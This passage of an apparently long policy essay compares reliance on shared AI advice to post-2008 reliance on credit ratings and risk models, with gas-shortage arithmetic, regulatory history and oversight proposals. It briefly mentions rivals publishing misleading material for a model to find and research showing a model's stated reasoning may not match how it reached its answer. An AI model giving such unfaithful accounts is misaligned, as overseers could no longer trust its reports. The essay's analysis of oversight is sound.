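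Foreign governments can consult the same model. A minister's human advisers do not usually tell a rival state what they would recommend, but anyone can put a minister's likely question to a commercial chatbot. A rival that knew which model a ministry used could try many versions of the question and prepare for the most common answer. It might also publish misleading material for the model to find when searching the web. This is conjecture, and the rival would not know what confidential facts the ministry had given the model. However, one critic of Kristersson warned that a skilled analyst could work out a government's strategy from small clues in its leader's questions.

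### Six finance ministries and a gas shortage

Suppose an accident closes a pipeline in October, and six neighbouring countries have to replace the gas. Each finance ministry can buy 10 million megawatt-hours now or wait a month. The price is €50 per megawatt-hour, and every ministry that buys now raises it by €10 for all of them. In fact, tankers already on their way will bring the price back to €50, so buying now is a mistake.

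If only one ministry makes the mistake of buying, it pays a price of €60 and wastes €100 million. If all six make it, each pays €110 and wastes €600 million. Their total waste is €3.6 billion, 36 times as much as when one ministry buys alone.

Suppose each ministry's own analysts have a 25 per cent chance of wrongly advising it to buy, and an AI has a 15 per cent chance. The table shows the average waste for all six countries together.

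| How the ministries decide | Chance that each buys too early | Average total waste |
|---|---|---|
| Own analysts, with independent errors | 25% | €338 million |
| All follow one AI | 15% | €540 million |
| Six AIs with an error correlation of 0.44 | 15% | €326 million |
| Six AIs with independent errors | 15% | €158 million |

The shared AI makes fewer mistakes than the analysts but leaves the countries worse off, because all six ministries make the same mistakes at the same time. It would do better than the analysts only if it were wrong less than 9.4 per cent of the time. The ministries do about as well with six different models as with their own analysts, if the models' errors are as correlated as those of the frontier models in the earlier test of judging answers.

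However, this comparison is too favorable to the analysts, because finance ministries already read the same International Monetary Fund forecasts and employ economists with similar training. If their analysts' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average waste would be €506 million, almost as much as with one shared AI.

Suppose one finance minister learns from her port authority that the tankers are close. The AI has advised her to buy, and the other five countries are already buying. If she waits and the tankers are late, homes in her country will go cold while her neighbours' stay warm, and voters will blame her alone. If she buys and the price falls, she will have wasted money, but so will the other five countries. She may ignore the port authority for that reason. She might also ignore it if she cared only about her citizens, because a winter without enough heating could harm them far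 more than losing €600 million.

An official who consults an AI privately can't share the blame with the AI, but she can share it with other officials who privately consulted it too. If six governments make the same decision, her voters may assume that six teams of experts reached it separately. If they knew that all six had followed one model, the agreement would be much weaker evidence of her competence.

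The ministries could avoid most of the damage by talking to one another. The Washington Post reported that foreign governments did this after the American tariff announcement, even though some were competitors. Six ministries that compared their plans would see that they were about to bid against each other and could buy the gas jointly. Each could also tell the AI that five other countries might be getting the same advice and ask whether it would still recommend buying, which banks could not do with a VaR model.

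A gas exporter might put the ministries' problem to the same AI and guess from its answer that all six were about to buy. The exporter could then hold back its cargoes for a few days and sell them at €110 instead of €50.

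## What did regulators change after 2008, and which changes would apply to AI advice?

In July 2010, Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis, required federal agencies to review every rule that mentioned credit ratings and replace the ratings with another standard of creditworthiness. Three months later the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published principles calling for authorities to remove ratings from their rules wherever possible. The Board also wanted banks and investors to assess credit risk themselves, since a manager might keep following ratings out of habit, or for lack of staff, after the rule was gone.

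The European Union was more cautious. Since 2013 its law has barred financial institutions from relying "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. The same law set 2020 as the date for deleting ratings from EU rules, but only if regulators had found an alternative. In 2016 the European Commission concluded that nothing could entirely replace ratings, and European banks still use them to calculate some of their capital requirements.

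### What American regulators used instead

According to Soroushian, regulators most often wrote a definition. A bank may treat a bond as investment grade if it determines that the issuer has "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments", wording very close to S&P's description of a BBB rating. The bank can still cite a rating, but it has to justify doing so, and its supervisor can reject the reasoning.

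A definition distinguishes fewer levels of risk than a scale of ratings. Under Basel II's standard table, a bank needed $1.6 million of capital to hold $100 million of an AA-rated company's bonds, and $12 million if the company was rated below BB-minus. The current American rules require $8 million for both, so a bank has no capital incentive to prefer the safer company. American regulators had never adopted that part of Basel II, but Section 939A made it hard for them to adopt anything similar. A senior bank examiner told Congress in 2011 that it was difficult to write definitions that could replace ratings.

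For tranches of pooled debts, regulators replaced the rating with a formula. It starts from the capital that a bank would need if it owned the whole pool, which is 4 per cent for ordinary home loans, and raises that figure as borrowers fall behind:

K = (1 − W) × 4% + W × 50%

W is the share of the loans with payments at least 90 days late. A further step calculates how much of K a particular tranche should bear. The table shows the result for $100 million of a tranche that loses money only after the pool has lost 10 per cent.

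| Share of loans seriously late | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1.6 million |
| 5% | $1.6 million |
| 10% | $3.5 million |
| 20% | $10.9 million |

An issuer can't shop around for a more generous formula or threaten to take its business elsewhere. But while borrowers are still paying, this tranche needs the same capital as an AAA tranche did under the 2001 rule. Soroushian suggests adding unemployment and house prices to the formula, which might give earlier warning. He also says banks have a strong incentive to design securities around the formula, as they did with the agencies' models.

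In other cases regulators switched to another outside source of assessments. Capital requirements for foreign government debt now depend on country classifications from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD itself warns that its classifications do not measure the risk of lending to a government.

### Ratings that stayed, and ratings nobody else can see

Section 939A did not bind the states, which regulate American insurers. After the crisis, state regulators stopped using ratings for insurers' mortgage securities and hired two asset managers, PIMCO and BlackRock, to model the likely losses. By 2015 BlackRock was doing all of this work. Issuers neither chose nor paid BlackRock, so it did not have the rating agencies' main conflict of interest. But insurers' capital for these securities now depended on one company's model, run on scenarios that the regulators chose, so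 a mistake in the model would affect every insurer that held them.

For most other bonds, the capital insurers must hold still depends on ratings. These increasingly include private ratings, which an agency shows only to the borrower and its investors. Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, compared 109 private ratings with their own assessments and found the ratings almost three notches higher on average. The association later withdrew that study for revision, so the figure is uncertain. Since January 2026, its staff have had formal power to challenge ratings that differ widely from their own assessments.

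A private rating can reduce an insurer's capital requirement as much as a public one, but outsiders can't compare it with the bond's later performance. In November 2025, UBS chairman Colm Kelleher said that insurers were shopping for ratings much as banks had done with subprime mortgages. UBS had experience with that practice, but it also competes with the private lenders he was criticising.

### Did regulators sabotage the reform?

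Partnoy thinks regulators "thwarted Congress's intent at every turn". He found that in 2017 rules still referred to ratings and institutions still followed the ratings mechanically. In his best example, Dodd-Frank exposed agencies to lawsuits if an issuer printed their ratings in its sales documents, so the agencies refused permission to print them. SEC rules required those documents to include the ratings of asset-backed securities, so the refusal threatened to halt sales of these securities. The SEC then let issuers leave the ratings out, and the agencies escaped the new liability.

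Soroushian, writing a year earlier, reported that federal regulators had rewritten most of the relevant rules. Both accounts can be true if investors kept using ratings after the rules stopped mentioning them. For example, a pension fund's trustees could keep an investment-grade mandate whatever the SEC did.

The liability episode supports Partnoy's charge, but it also shows how dependent the market was on ratings. If the SEC had not relented, lenders who fund car loans by selling securities might have had to stop lending. Reluctance among American officials does not fully explain the failure to replace ratings, because the European Commission, which was not acting on Congress's instructions, also failed to find a full replacement. Ratings cost each reader almost nothing, covered thousands of borrowers and used one scale. Each substitute was worse in at least one of these respects.

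Partnoy calls reliance on ratings "sticky" and warns policymakers elsewhere against giving private companies a similar role. The main lesson for AI is that it is much easier to keep a model's answer out of a rule than to remove it after organizations have dismissed the staff who could do the work without it.

### Repairs to the risk models

Regulators let banks keep using their own risk models but changed what the models measure. In 2009 the Basel Committee made banks calculate a second VaR using data from a year of severe market stress, so that a few calm years could no longer make a portfolio look safe. It later decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases.

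The earlier loan, which had a 0.9 per cent chance of costing a bank $10 million, had a 99 per cent VaR of zero. Its expected shortfall is $3.6 million, because the default accounts for 0.9 percentage points of the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes. For two independent loans the figure is $7.2 million, so a bank that adds up its departments' figures no longer understates its total risk. But like VaR, expected shortfall has to be estimated from past data or assumptions. If returns follow a bell curve, it is almost identical to the old 99 per cent VaR.

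Countries have been slow to adopt the new market-risk standard. Canada and Japan use it, but the EU has postponed it to 2027 and Britain has postponed the part for banks' internal models to 2028. American regulators proposed the switch in 2023 but did not finalise that proposal, and large American banks were still using VaR, with stressed VaR added, in 2026.

The Committee also limited how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own models. Suppose a bank's models produce risk-weighted assets of $40 billion, while the regulators' standard table produces $100 billion. Before the change, the bank needed $3.2 billion of capital. Under the full limit, it must use at least 72.5 per cent of the standard figure, which raises the requirement to $5.8 billion. The EU is phasing this in, and its limit for 2026 is 55 per cent, or $4.4 billion. Large American banks already have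 to meet the standard requirement in full. The limit protects against an over-optimistic model, but it makes every bank more dependent on the same table, and it does not stop banks from buying a dangerous asset that the table treats as safe.

American regulators issued guidance on models in 2011 that asked for "effective challenge". A bank had to have competent people with a reason to question a model and enough influence to get it changed. UBS had people who saw parts of its problem before 2007, but they lacked that influence.

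### How a common stress test makes banks alike

In a stress test, a regulator works out whether each bank would survive a severe recession. In the first big American test, in 2009, regulators examined 19 banks and found that ten needed another $75 billion of capital between them. The Federal Reserve used its own models for later tests, so a bank could not pass by using optimistic models of its own.

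But a bank can also pass by choosing assets on which the test assumes small losses. Suppose two kinds of loan are equally profitable, and the test assumes that the first would lose 2 per cent in a recession and the second 6 per cent. A bank with $1 billion to lend needs $20 million to cover the assumed losses on the first kind and $60 million on the second. Every bank has the same reason to choose the first. If the next recession hits those loans hardest, all the banks will be in trouble at the same time, even though they passed the test.

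The Federal Reserve long kept the details of its stress-test models secret. One reason it gave was "model monoculture", its term for banks holding more similar assets and copying its models instead of developing their own. Banks objected that they couldn't plan for a requirement they couldn't predict, or point out mistakes in models they couldn't see. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models for comment, which would make their errors easier to find but the tests easier to game.

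### What financial supervisors now say about AI

In 2024 the Financial Stability Board named correlated behaviour in markets as one of four ways in which AI could threaten financial stability. The others were dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and unreliable models or data. Its 2025 report discussed how authorities could monitor these risks, which many were only beginning to do. In June 2026 it published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which lists twelve voluntary practices for firms.

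The draft says human involvement provides effective oversight only if the person has the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It says firms should record when staff override an AI, study the pattern, and investigate anyone who approves every recommendation. The final version, published on 15 October, asks for more intensive oversight of high-risk uses and clear triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It also drops the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees".

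None of the twelve practices in the draft involves considering which models a firm's competitors use. The draft does warn that common models could cause herding, and suggests exercises involving several firms and their AI suppliers. But a bank could follow all twelve practices, choose the model that best suits its needs and end up with the same one as everybody else, a position much like that of the first banks to adopt VaR.

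Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good practice four days after the Board's final version and proposed no new rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the regulator found some firms had introduced AI before deciding who was responsible for it, and that their staff had no clear way to challenge the AI's decisions when problems appeared.

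In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that a human can realistically check everything an AI agent does and suggests that authorities may need a way to halt trading across a market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. So far, though, trading firms seem to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, to find out what would make AI traders herd. *Project Logos* (2026), a short outline from BIS, describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. Researchers will compare them with traders that follow fixed rules, put both under stress and try out ways of changing their behaviour. The project was announced in June 2026 and was still under way, so it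 can't yet settle whether shared models cause herding. In experiments published by the European Central Bank, copies of one model disagreed, which is a reason not to assume the answer.

### Keeping the AI's answer from being enough

The simplest measure to borrow is a ban on rules that let an AI's answer decide a case. A planning officer could use a model's recommendation as evidence, but could not refuse an application on that basis alone. EU data protection law already restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, could itself count as an automated decision if lenders drew heavily on it. A decision may therefore fall under the restriction even if an official signs the final letter.

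Such a ban makes decisions slower and less consistent. Two officers may treat identical applications differently, and an applicant who gets the worse result has a fair complaint.

It would probably fail because of paperwork. If an officer has to explain every override but can follow the AI without comment, following it is easier, even though no rule requires it. An appeal body could have the same effect by treating agreement with the AI as proof of care, as the judge did with Moody's manual in 1922. The agency could ask for reasons in both cases, but an officer can get the AI to write them. The Financial Stability Board's draft mentions research showing that a language model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer. In that case, the reasons on file would not explain the officer's decision or the model's.

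### Making officials form their own view

Officials who must assess a case independently need to do so before they see the AI's answer, or they may simply agree with it. Suppose an agency decides 20,000 cases a year and an initial judgement takes 15 minutes. Recording an initial judgement in every case would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time officials. Recording one in a random tenth of cases would take 500 hours and still show how often officials changed their minds after seeing the AI's answer, and whether they were right to.

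Counting overrides would be easier but could mislead. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and two officers each override it 60 times. One corrects 50 mistakes and introduces 10 new ones, leaving 60 mistakes. The other overrides at random, so she corrects about 6 and introduces about 54, leaving about 148, which is worse than if she had accepted every answer. To tell the two officers apart, the agency needs to know which answers were right, and it will never know that for many public decisions.

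The duty could also become a formality. International bank standards require banks that use ratings to check them, but a bank's own assessment can only raise its capital requirement. This prevents abuse, but it also means a bank gains nothing from checking carefully. An official who expects trouble whenever she disagrees with the AI would have a similar reason not to look for its mistakes. She could also consult a chatbot on her phone before recording a view that is supposed to be independent.

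### Choosing models that make different mistakes

An agency could use a second model to decide which cases its officers should examine. In the table's hypothetical example, the main model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and officers examine every case on which the two models give different answers.

| Second model | Cases to examine | Main model's mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong, error correlation 0.8 | 36 | 18 |
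| 10% wrong, error correlation 0.44 | 101 | 50 |
| 15% wrong, independent errors | 220 | 85 |

The least accurate second model catches the most mistakes but requires about six times as much work as the first. The second model need not be a language model. In one of the Financial Stability Board's examples, a lender keeps running its old statistical model alongside a new AI model and compares their results.

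Models from two companies can make the same mistakes, just as a second credit rating gave investors little protection before 2008. An agency using two models would have to measure the correlation between their errors on its own cases, and measure it again whenever either supplier updated its model. Managers would also be tempted to drop the less accurate model, because most of the extra cases it flags are ones the main model got right. And if a central purchasing office bought the same excellent pair for every department, each department would catch more mistakes, but they would all miss the same ones.

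### Rehearsing a shared mistake

A government can test what would happen if AI models made a particular mistake without knowing whether today's models would make it. It could give several departments the same exercise, plant the same wrong recommendation in each one's AI system, and see who notices.

The Bank of England has run a similar exercise without AI. About 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms said how they would respond to a market shock, then responded again after learning what the others would do. Some investment funds had been counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make. No firm could have discovered this by testing only itself. Governments that might compete for the same supplies, like the six in the earlier gas shortage, could do the same.

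An exercise like this takes up senior people's time, and rival governments may not want to reveal their plans. Officials who know they are being tested will also check more carefully than usual. Planting a few wrong recommendations in routine work would give a more realistic result, but the agency would have to catch each one before it reached an applicant.

Passing a test could also create false confidence if the designers chose a mistake that their own model helped them think of. And if every department adopted the same fallback afterwards, such as calling the same outside expert, the government would have a new source that everyone relied on. Changing the scenario each time and letting departments devise their own fallbacks would reduce that risk, but would make it harder to tell whether the departments were improving.
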